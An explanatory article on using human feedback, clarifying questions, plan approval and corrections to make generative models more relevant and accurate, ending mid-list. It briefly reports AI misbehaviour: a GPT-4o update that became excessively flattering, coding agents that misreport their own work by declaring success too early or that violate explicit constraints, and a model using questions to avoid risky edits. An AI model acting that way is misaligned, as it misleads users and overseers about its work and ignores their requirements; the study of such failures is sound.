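# Using human feedback and participation to make generative models more relevant and accurate

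## What human feedback can change in a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. People can improve its outputs while it works on a request by supplying background, answering questions and correcting drafts, which changes the material the model works from. They can also leave judgments, such as ratings and edits, that developers later use to train the model, which changes the model itself. How long feedback has an effect, and whom it affects, depends mostly on whether it changes the material or the model.

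### How a request becomes an output

The mechanics are easiest to see in a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. It is a large neural network whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The network takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Each drawn token stays in the text, so if "the" is drawn instead of "all", the rest of the sentence has to continue from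 "the". A full answer takes hundreds of draws, so the model in effect defines a probability distribution over whole outputs, and any one answer is a sample from it.

Developers can make a model's choice of each token less random. A low temperature setting concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, while a high one spreads it out. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a chosen share of the probability, such as 90 percent. *Large Language Models*, a 2026 University of Washington lecture, compares the methods on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", nucleus sampling with "known for its stunning architecture", and unrestricted sampling, in a deliberately silly example, with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

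How much the answers vary depends on the task. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer-support records and asked it three questions ten times each, such as what the customers' main pain points were. They then matched the themes in each pair of answers by meaning and scored disagreement from 0, when every theme had a match in the other answer, to 1, when none did. The average score was 0.765, so for two lists of equal length, fewer than a quarter of the themes matched. Answers vary less when a question has one short answer. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes eight runs of a 44-question form on a single paper, in which the average similarity was 0.921 for answers giving the paper's publication reference and 0.664 for the form as a whole. Greedy decoding does not remove the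 variation entirely, because the computing systems that run the models are not perfectly repeatable. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of outcomes on school mathematics problems changed when models ran a second time with identical settings, about as often for the better as for the worse.

A bad answer may be an unlucky sample from a model that usually answers the question well, or it may be the model's usual answer. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports exam scores that varied by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs, and warns that a model can be consistent and still systematically wrong, for instance by misreading restrictive wording every time. Asking again may fix an unlucky sample but does little about a habitual error, which takes new information in the conversation or new weights to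 fix.

### Relevance and accuracy

Relevance is how well an output serves what the person wanted, including needs they did not state. Accuracy is whether the claims in an output are true and its code, plan or answer is correct.

Suppose someone asks, "How long should I boil an egg so the yolk stays runny?" The answer "twenty minutes" is relevant but false, because it will give them a hard yolk. "Most of the fat in an egg is in the yolk" is true but irrelevant. "About six minutes" would work for most people. A cook at 3,000 meters, where water boils at roughly 90 degrees Celsius, needs longer, but the cook's altitude isn't in the question.

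Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, argue from research on human behavior that people often turn to an AI system with vague aims and work out what they want as they go. Someone who requests an essay before settling on its argument will get a polished draft, which may then determine the argument for them. In such a case, nobody could have specified in advance what a relevant output would be. Accuracy is easier to specify because the facts the essay relies on do not depend on who requested it.

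A single overall score combines accuracy and fluency. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of early work on feedback, illustrates this with a Portuguese sentence that calls Portuguese food the best in the world. The translation calls it the worst and also contains a small grammatical error. A score of 0.7 would not identify either problem, whereas separate marks would show a major accuracy error and a minor fluency error.

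The answer that people prefer can still be false. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an item from a 2022 data set of human preferences, in which the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer falsely claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies", while the rejected answer is just "Yes". Jurafsky and Martin observe that training on such pairs still seems to help as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, though it may be better for reasons unrelated to truth.

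### Where a person can act

What a person types in a conversation becomes part of the text the model continues. It changes the probabilities of the next tokens but not the model's weights, so when the conversation ends, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, "whatever was learned has vanished". Training changes the weights, so its effects last beyond a single conversation and extend to others.

| Point | What the person does | Does the effect outlast the conversation? | Whom it affects |
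|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Writes the request, adds documents or examples, answers a clarifying question | Normally no | The person asking |
| During generation | Stops the model, changes its direction, approves or refuses a step | Normally no | The person asking |
| On the finished output | Points out an error, requests another version | Normally no | The person asking |
| In later training | Supplies ratings, comparisons, corrections or example outputs | Yes, until further training alters it | Everyone who uses the trained model |

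Human input can sometimes affect more than the current conversation. Many products store facts about a user, such as a preference for the programming language Python, and insert them into later conversations. The effect then persists for that user without any change to the model's weights. Developers also place a fixed text, called the system prompt, before every request. Edits to the system prompt are made before generation, but they affect every user of the product for as long as they stay in place. A correction that a user types for their own benefit can also become training data if the company keeps it for that purpose.

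Human input given before the model responds does not help relevance and accuracy equally. Jurafsky and Martin cite work from 2022 in which including worked examples in a request improved results even when the answers in the examples were wrong. The examples seem mainly to convey the task and the form of the output. Someone who wants the facts right has more reason to supply the facts than to supply examples, for instance by attaching the document that contains them.

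Human intervention during generation used to mean little more than pressing a stop button. It matters more with agents, which are language models that call other programs to search, calculate or change files. A typical agent cycles through reasoning, taking an action and reading the result, and a person can step in between actions. Some effects of these actions can outlast the conversation, such as the deletion of a file.

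Training a model on user feedback can also change its responses to people who gave none, as happened with ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had made the chatbot excessively flattering. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) note that the company named a new training signal, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one contributing factor.

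### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, most of it from the web. This training alone does not produce an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Instead of answering, it continued the text plausibly with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

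Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples or signals. In its simplest form, developers pair each request with an output that a person has written or approved. The model predicts that output token by token, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the approved tokens slightly more probable. With many thousands of varied pairs, a model learns to follow instructions that were not among them. This method ignores outputs that people rejected, although Fernandes and colleagues point out that these may also hold useful information. It is also an imprecise way to improve accuracy because, as Yang observes in *Human in the Loop*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, imitating human text treats important errors, such as made-up facts, the same as unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym.

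Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The model, called the policy in this setting, produces answers to a request, and each answer receives a score. Training makes higher-scored answers more likely and lower-scored ones less likely, so the model learns from bad answers too. Because training uses far more scores than people could give by hand, developers often train a reward model on human judgments to predict the scores. In mathematics and some other fields, a program can check the answer directly, so the score reflects correctness. But a program checks only what it was written to check. Jurafsky and Martin describe training tasks in which a program confirms that an essay has more than 30 sentences and includes certain keywords, and an essay full of mistakes could pass.

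### What users, raters and experts can know

Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot a lease and asks for a summary to find out whether the flat allows dogs. The tenant sees at once that the summary leaves out pets. A rater, someone paid or recruited to judge outputs, sees the same lease, request and summary but has to guess what the tenant wants to know. However, the rater has time to compare the summary with the lease line by line, which the tenant hoped to avoid doing. A housing lawyer might notice that the summary accurately reports a clause that local law makes void.

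Users are thus the best source on relevance, although Jo and colleagues caution that they may still be working out what they want. Frik and colleagues add that user feedback is cheap, plentiful, and comes with its context, and that it may be more representative than feedback from trained annotators. Users are a weaker source on accuracy because many asked the question without knowing the answer, though they can report that code crashed or that a restaurant had closed.

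Experts can catch errors that others miss, and they can give feedback that applies to more than one output. Yang gives the example of a radiologist, who can label X-rays one at a time or describe which region matters in X-rays generally. The general description affects many more cases, and so does any mistake in it. Yang advises caution with large changes that nobody has thought through.

People also disagree about the same output, and Fernandes and colleagues concede that a single scoring function may fail to capture this. If a second tenant, who has no dog, likes the summary, both tenants may be right about its relevance. But whether the clause is void is a question of accuracy, so if two lawyers disagree about it, one of them is probably mistaken, or the law is unsettled.

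### The origin in document search

The practice of steering a system by marking its results began in document search, decades before generative models. Rocchio and Salton (1965), in *Information search optimization and interactive retrieval techniques*, argued that a search system serves many users with different needs and should give each of them a role in determining the search strategy. Joseph Rocchio's method for doing so became known as relevance feedback. The searcher runs a first query and marks some of the documents found as relevant and others as not. The system then computes a new query:

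**q₁ = α q₀ + β r − γ n**

Here q₀ is the original query, a list with one weight per term. r and n are the averages of the documents marked relevant and nonrelevant, and α, β and γ set how much q₀, r and n each count. *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm*, a page from a textbook on search, suggests values of 1, 0.75 and 0.15. γ is small because positive marks have proved much more useful than negative ones. If a term's new weight is negative, the system sets it to zero.

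Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, supply convenient numbers for two terms, "retrieval" and "information". The query "retrieval of information" has the weights (0.7, 0.3), a document on information science has (0.2, 0.8) and a document on retrieval systems has (0.9, 0.1). To rank a document, the system multiplies its weights by those of the query and adds the products. This gives 0.38 for information science and 0.66 for retrieval systems, which comes first. Now the searcher marks information science as relevant and retrieval systems as nonrelevant:

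- retrieval: 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.715
- information: 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.885

With the new query the two documents score about 0.85 and 0.73, and their order is reversed.

Like Rocchio's method, a correction typed to a chatbot changes the request but not the underlying system. But Rocchio's method could only select among existing documents, so it could make the results more relevant without correcting any errors in the documents themselves. A generative model writes new text in every round, so it can introduce a new error while fixing an old one.

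Rocchio tested the method on a very small collection, with very positive results. Harman, in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques*, explains why simple before-and-after comparisons overstated the benefit of this kind of feedback: much of the apparent gain came from documents that the searcher had already seen and marked, which moved up the list. Salton and Buckley removed those documents before measuring and still concluded that one round of feedback could raise precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, by 50 to 150 percent. Short queries tended to gain the most. With their best method, the improvement was about 160 percent on a collection whose queries averaged 9 terms and 47 percent on one whose queries averaged 28. Salton and Buckley's explanation is that short queries are often incomplete, and the marked documents supply the missing terms.

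## Asking the user before generating

Short search queries gained the most from feedback because they left terms out. Requests to generative models also leave things out, and a model can ask a clarifying question before generating the output. Answering takes the user time, so asking makes sense only when the answer would improve the output enough to justify that time.

### What a question is worth

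Decision theory has a measure for this, the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the best expected outcome after the answer, minus the best expected outcome now:

**V(a) = E[best(h, a, o)] − best(h)**

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question and o is the user's answer. "Best" is the highest expected utility any output can reach given the information in brackets, where utility measures how well the output serves the user. E averages over the answers the user might give, weighted by their probability.

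Suppose someone asks a model to shorten a report. They may want a one-page summary (probability 0.6) or the whole report in tighter sentences (0.4). The right kind of output has a utility of 1 and the wrong kind 0.2.

- If the model does not ask, it should write the summary, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.
- If it asks and the user answers correctly, it can produce the right kind, for a utility of 1.
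- The question is worth 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, so the model should ask only if reading and answering it costs the user less than that.

If the summary had a probability of 0.9, the question would be worth only 0.08. Higher stakes make the question more valuable. If a wrong guess overwrote a file and had a utility of −1, the question would be worth 0.8 at the original odds. If users misread the question one time in five, its value would drop from 0.32 to 0.16 because their answers would be less reliable.

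A question is useless if every answer would lead to the same output. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The model could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The request specifies neither, but if the picture is for a furniture catalog, the table probably matters more.

Instead of asking, a system can guess and let the user correct it. In the report example, the user would have to answer every question but correct only 40 percent of guesses. If answering and correcting take equal effort and a wrong first attempt does no harm, guessing is less work for the user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into a system called REVOIR. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model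 simulating the users. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct its answers.

Sometimes a model can cover both cases in its answer rather than ask which one applies. Few people boil eggs at 3,000 meters, so asking every cook for their altitude would be a nuisance. The model can just add the four words "longer at high altitude" to its answer.

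### Estimating the value

In practice, these probabilities have to be estimated. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a language model to do this. The model lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility, and proposes some questions. For each question, it predicts the likely answers and works out how they would change the probabilities and the best action. It then asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acts at once.

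A common alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, such as 90 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be, so developers have to retune it for each task. Dong and colleagues varied the stakes by making a correct guess worth 1 point in an animal guessing game and 10 points in a medical diagnosis. Across these and two shopping and travel tasks, their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

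Reducing uncertainty is a poor goal in itself, because some uncertainty makes no difference to the output. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of their system, REVOIR, that chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty. Its answers were about as correct as the original's, but this version and a similar one with a stopping threshold needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Extra reasoning did not solve the problem either. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR asked very few questions, apparently because it spent the extra effort composing its answer.

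*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) treats disagreement between models as a sign that a request is unclear. Five language models answer the same request, and software groups the answers by meaning. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread that is zero when all five answers fall in one group. The method suggests a question when entropy reaches 0.45. With natural logarithms, one differing answer is enough, since a four-to-one split gives 0.50. The method picks the candidate question whose simulated answer most reduces the disagreement.

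Disagreement between models is an imperfect sign that a request is incomplete. Models may give different answers because the question is hard, or the same answer because they all make the same unfounded assumption. Yang and colleagues therefore used another model to judge whether the request was complete, and a further model to resolve conflicts between that judgment and the disagreement signal. They then trained a single model on the resulting examples. It correctly decided whether to ask the user in 87 percent of cases on one test set but only 65 percent on another.

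A model that asks often does not necessarily know when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model that asked about 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask for 84 percent of all instructions, both vague and clear. Other methods asked about vague instructions equally often but had lower overall accuracy, which means they asked about clear instructions more often.

### Asking early in a long task

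A wrong assumption does more harm when an agent acts on it for many steps. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from 84 task descriptions and gave it back to the agents at different points in the work. The table covers a set of short tasks that involve calling other programs, and shows the share on which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the description left out what to produce, and "input" means it left out which data to use.

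| When the agent got the missing information | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Giving an agent the goal after 10 percent of the work helped almost as much as giving it at the start, but by 70 percent it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information stays useful until about halfway, because agents can find some of it themselves. In their figures, though, little of the benefit remained after 30 percent of the work, and the groups of tasks were small.

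When models decided for themselves when to ask questions, they did not ask at the right time. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through and Claude 50 percent, which was too late if the missing information was the goal.

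Models also tend to ask about the gaps in an instruction that are easiest to put into words. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that coding agents asked more often when an instruction did not identify its target, such as which of several failed workspaces to delete. They did not ask more often when the purpose was vague or when a mistake could do more damage, though by the calculation above, greater possible damage should make them ask more. One model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in a rival program, OpenCode, perhaps because Codex offers "ask the user" as an explicit action.

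*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete requests, estimates that clarification would raise the success rate by 17.4 percentage points more when part of the goal is missing than when the goal is ambiguous.

Agents can often look for an answer before they ask. A coding agent, for example, may find a program's intended behavior in its tests. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice mathematically. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the records an agent can search contain the answer, and that each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30 percent chance of success. That drops to 21 percent after one failure and 14 percent after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer is not there. At some point, interrupting the user becomes better than searching again.

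The right moment to ask also depends on what else the agent can do. If part of the task does not depend on the missing information, the agent can ask early, work on that part while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When one person supervises several agents, a question from one delays the answers to the others. Wang and colleagues designed a rule that accounts for these delays. In simulations, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three simpler rules.

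### Training a model to recover missing details

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. The difficulty is knowing which questions were good, since nobody normally has a record of what the user left out. Pranav M R and colleagues get around this by starting from a complete description and removing parts of it. They used detailed descriptions of photographs, and their training procedure has five steps:

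1. A language model breaks a description into separate details and writes a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the car red?"
2. Software hides between 1 and 15 of the details, favoring important ones, and a language model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request for an image.
3. The model in training sees only this request. It asks one question for each hidden detail, without knowing how many there are.
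4. A simulated user, played by another model that has the full description, answers each question without volunteering anything else.
5. The model in training writes a final description, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores outputs in place of a person) runs the checks. The reward is the share of hidden details that the description contains.

The model attempts each request 32 times, and reinforcement learning favors the attempts that recover more details than average. A detail that is easy to guess from the request appears in nearly every attempt, so it gives little advantage. Attempts beat the average mostly by asking better questions.

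Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights. On new descriptions, it recovered 78.2 percent of the hidden details, compared with 27.7 percent before training. When it was not allowed to ask questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so it had learned to ask rather than to guess. It was less good at choosing when to stop, and when it was given that choice, it asked fewer questions and recovered fewer details.

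They then tested the model with 76 people in a preregistered study. The participants completed 456 sessions, half with the trained model and half with the untrained one. In each session, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image matching it, and answered as many of the model's questions as they liked, up to 15. An image generator then produced a picture from the model's final description.

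| Average per session | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in all questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |

The similarity gain compares the final picture with one generated from the participant's first request, on a scale where identical images score 1. Training nearly doubled the gain, but both gains were small, probably in part because participants could see the photograph and wrote long first requests, typically 74 words, that left out less than those in training. With the trained model, participants answered fewer questions and finished 18 percent sooner, although each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17.

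The study shows that practice with simulated users can carry over to real ones. But the participants had a fixed target picture they could look at whenever they wanted. The people Jo and colleagues describe, who are still working out what they want, have no such picture. Pranav M R and colleagues also concede that a higher similarity score does not prove that users would be more satisfied.

### Questions that people can answer

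A question about something important is still useless if the user does not know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem with bug reports from real software projects. They removed information from the reports and had a coding agent try to fix the bugs, counting a fix as successful if it passed the project's tests. The agent succeeded on 23.7 percent of the 700 incomplete reports, compared with 43.8 percent of the full versions.

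Information about the error, such as the error message, was more strongly associated with success than details about how to make the fix, which came next, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank them firmly. Still, the finding makes sense because an error message often shows where in the code to look.

A question counted as answerable by the user if the full bug report contained the information and the incomplete version did not. Answerable questions, such as "Which Python version?", tended to be about things a user can see or do, whereas "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's internal workings, which the person reporting a bug may never have seen.

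Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained another model with 8 billion weights, CLARITI, to write questions before the coding agent started work. An LLM judge scored each set of questions on four points:

- whether the report already contained the answers
- whether the questions were specific to the report and different from each other
- whether the user could answer them
- how strongly the kind of information they asked for was associated with success

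They tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports with a simulated user who took answers from the full report.

| Questions written by | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI came within three reports of GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, in the number of bugs fixed, with 41 percent fewer questions. Error information was the subject of 26 percent of its questions, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, only 24.4 percent of bugs were fixed, hardly more than with no questions.

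The test for answerability is approximate because a real user could run a command to find something the original report never mentioned, or might have forgotten something it did mention. By this test, only about 37 percent of the questions from either model were answerable.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens later

Training on human feedback usually rewards each reply on its own, so a clarifying question scores badly because it delivers nothing yet. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. After each candidate reply, a simulated user and the model continue for a few turns. The score combines the quality of the eventual result with an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. The reward for the original reply is the average score over several simulated continuations.

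One example in the CollabLLM paper is a request for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote code immediately and added steps the user hadn't requested, such as deleting common words like "the". CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences and then wrote code that passed every test. The original model's reply scored higher on a reward for immediate helpfulness because it looked more complete, but CollabLLM's question scored higher on the reward based on later turns.

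Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each person worked with the original model (Llama-3.1-8B), the same model with an instruction to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 percent. The instruction alone slowed the work, and one participant complained that the assistant "asked me the same questions over and over."

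CollabLLM also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent for the original model, but also on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from about 10 percent. A model can also learn to ask for the wrong reason. Composer, a coding model, used questions to avoid risky edits.

The participants rated their own documents, and nobody checked the facts in them. The study is therefore good evidence that the assistant became more relevant and pleasant to work with, but it provides little evidence about accuracy.

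### Less checking after a question

Questions can also change how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half directly.

Each participant received three answers. One met all the requirements in the task description, and the other two each broke one of them. In a task about buying a smart lock, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then wrongly recommend a lock that suited their preference but took two weeks to arrive.

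| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Participants whom the assistant had questioned were more satisfied and felt that it understood their needs better. They also spent less time reading the answer and said they felt less need to double-check it. Overall acceptance was 0.38 standard deviations higher and reading time 0.54 lower, which are small to medium effects by the usual convention.

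Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for wrong ones. The questions thus made people more willing to accept an answer, whether right or wrong, without making them noticeably worse at telling good answers from bad. Some of the extra acceptance was a benefit, since people asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences.

Most of the wrong answers that participants accepted were on topics the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60 percent of the answers with an error on such a topic and 43 percent of those with an error elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed a topic with the assistant and see their preference in the answer, they treat the matter as settled. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the better-fitting answer.

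By design, two-thirds of the answers were wrong in both groups. In real use, the user's replies should prevent some errors. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, asking would have to reduce the number of wrong answers by a quarter to keep people from accepting more of them than they would without it. It may not prevent that many errors of this kind, because *AM-Bench* estimates that clarification mainly helps agents complete tasks and does little to stop them from breaking constraints. However, the participants had no personal stake in the decisions, and people may check more carefully when their own money is involved.

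### Keeping the requirements in view

It would be more useful to show each of the user's firm requirements next to the relevant part of the answer than to list them all beside it. For instance, "installed within one week" could appear next to "delivery takes two weeks", so the reader would see the conflict without searching for it. A list alone is probably not enough, because participants in the experiment already had the requirements to the left of the chat and still accepted half of the wrong answers.

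Zheng and colleagues propose that the interface show which requirements the system has checked and which parts of the answer rest on assumptions. They warn against simply marking a topic as covered, because that could make people even less likely to look at it. They also propose that the assistant ask a question after the answer, such as whether the proposed schedule fits the user's deadline. This takes more of the user's time, so they would reserve it for the requirements that matter most.

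They also suggest that the system check more carefully the parts of an answer that follow from its questions, since people are least likely to catch errors there. A program can check a delivery date or a price limit without taking any of the user's time. Zheng and colleagues have not tested any of these designs, but researchers could do so with the same method, by planting the same errors, adding the new display or check, and counting how many wrong answers people still accept.

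## Correcting and redirecting an output during the conversation

People often realize what their request left out only when they see the result. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that software developers rarely give a coding agent a full specification. Instead, they refine their requests turn by turn and often change direction when they see what the agent produces. Once a model has started work, a user can intervene in five main ways.

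| Action | Information that reaches the model | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or change a plan | Whether the intended steps are right, before the model takes them | Reading the plan and knowing enough to spot a bad step |
| Interrupt | That something is wrong now, plus anything the user adds | Watching the work as it happens |
| Choose among alternatives | Which option is best, but not why | Reading every option |
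| Edit one part and have the rest redone | The exact wording of that part | Finding the error and writing the correct version |
| Say what is wrong | Anything from the existence of an error to its full correction | Finding the error, then typing one word or several sentences |

Users can choose among drafts without writing anything, but their choice conveys little information. Picking one of four equally likely drafts gives the model two bits, as much as two yes-or-no answers. If the model often makes the same mistake, all four drafts may contain it, in which case the user's choice can't reveal it.

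### Interactive translation

Translators were editing one part of an output and having a program redo the rest long before ChatGPT appeared. *TranSmart* (2021), a description of one such system, cites a paper on the idea from 1997. The usual procedure, as *An Interactive Machine Translation Framework for Modernizing Historical Documents* (2019) sets it out, has four steps:

1. The program proposes a full translation.
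2. Reading from the left, the translator corrects the first wrong word. This implicitly approves every word before it.
3. The program keeps the approved words and the correction, and generates a new ending.
4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3 until the translator accepts the whole sentence.

In one example of translating old Spanish into modern Spanish, the program's fifth word is "así", and the translator replaces it with "me". The program must then continue from "¡Bendito sea Dios, que me". A language model can work the same way without modification, since it always generates the next token from the text so far. One corrected word can therefore repair several later ones, though the program may also change later words that were already right.

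*QuickEdit* (2017) describes a method that needs no typing. The translator crosses out unwanted words and the program rewrites the sentence without them, but it has to guess what should replace them. *IMTLab* (2023) compares four interactive methods in tests with three human translators. Correcting from left to right took the least editing, although another method took about as little and responded faster.

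In a small controlled trial reported in *IntelliCAT* (2021), nine participants each translated under three conditions. They took an average of 1,179 seconds from scratch, 688 seconds when they edited a machine translation, and 556 seconds when the program also marked likely errors and suggested replacements. The draft saved far more time than the help with correcting it. *Synslator* (2023) reports a similarly modest gain from a three-week trial with ten professional translators, in which interactive completion made editing 13 percent more efficient.

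### Approving plans and interrupting agents

A plan is usually the easiest thing to correct, because the agent has not yet acted on it. Changing the plan also gives the agent missing information at the start of a task, when Gulati and colleagues found that such information helps most.

People seem to concentrate on plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, according to a model's analysis of the transcripts.

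By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off and step in only when they see a problem. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), while only 5 percent of interruptions changed the requirements.

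Most corrections come after the agent has finished its turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns but pushed back after about 46 percent, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. Anthropic found instead that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters and may not work like typical users.

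Tang and colleagues examined what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions with various coding agents, using a language model to identify 16,118 breakdowns. In 38 percent of breakdowns the agent violated an explicit constraint, in 27 percent it misread what the developer wanted, and in 23 percent it misreported its own work, for example by declaring success too early. These categories could overlap. The transcripts showed a resolution for only 9 percent of breakdowns, and 91 percent of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the developer. The 91 percent figure probably overstates how much agents depend on correction, because the method counted a breakdown only if the developer objected and so missed mistakes that agents fixed unprompted.

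How well users can correct an output depends on how well they understand the problem. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found verifiable evidence of eventual success in 4 percent of novices' sessions and 15 percent of experts'. Novices gave up without any code in 19 percent of such sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Expertise means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knows the rules a program must enforce can count as an expert without being a programmer. But a model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that went well may have made its user seem more expert.

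An interruption also leaves the model with half-finished work based on old information. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped models partway through reasoning about mathematics and programming problems and inserted information that changed the correct answer, such as a new value for one of the quantities. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the update came late. When the update came 30 percent of the way through, about 80 percent of the resulting errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, where the model failed to confirm the new information and use it. When asked to answer faster, some models stopped reasoning at once and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call panic.

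Adding a short instruction solved the problem with updates on easier mathematics but only reduced it on harder mathematics and programming. The main tests used open-weight models because commercial services did not allow outsiders to insert text into a model's reasoning. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that six powerful models, some of them commercial, also had difficulty when users interrupted long tasks on websites.

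### How much a correction needs to say

To measure what different kinds of correction are worth, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, together with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model then made four faulty versions of each answer:

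- **Reversed causality:** the answer has a rise in interest rates causing high inflation, when inflation caused the rise.
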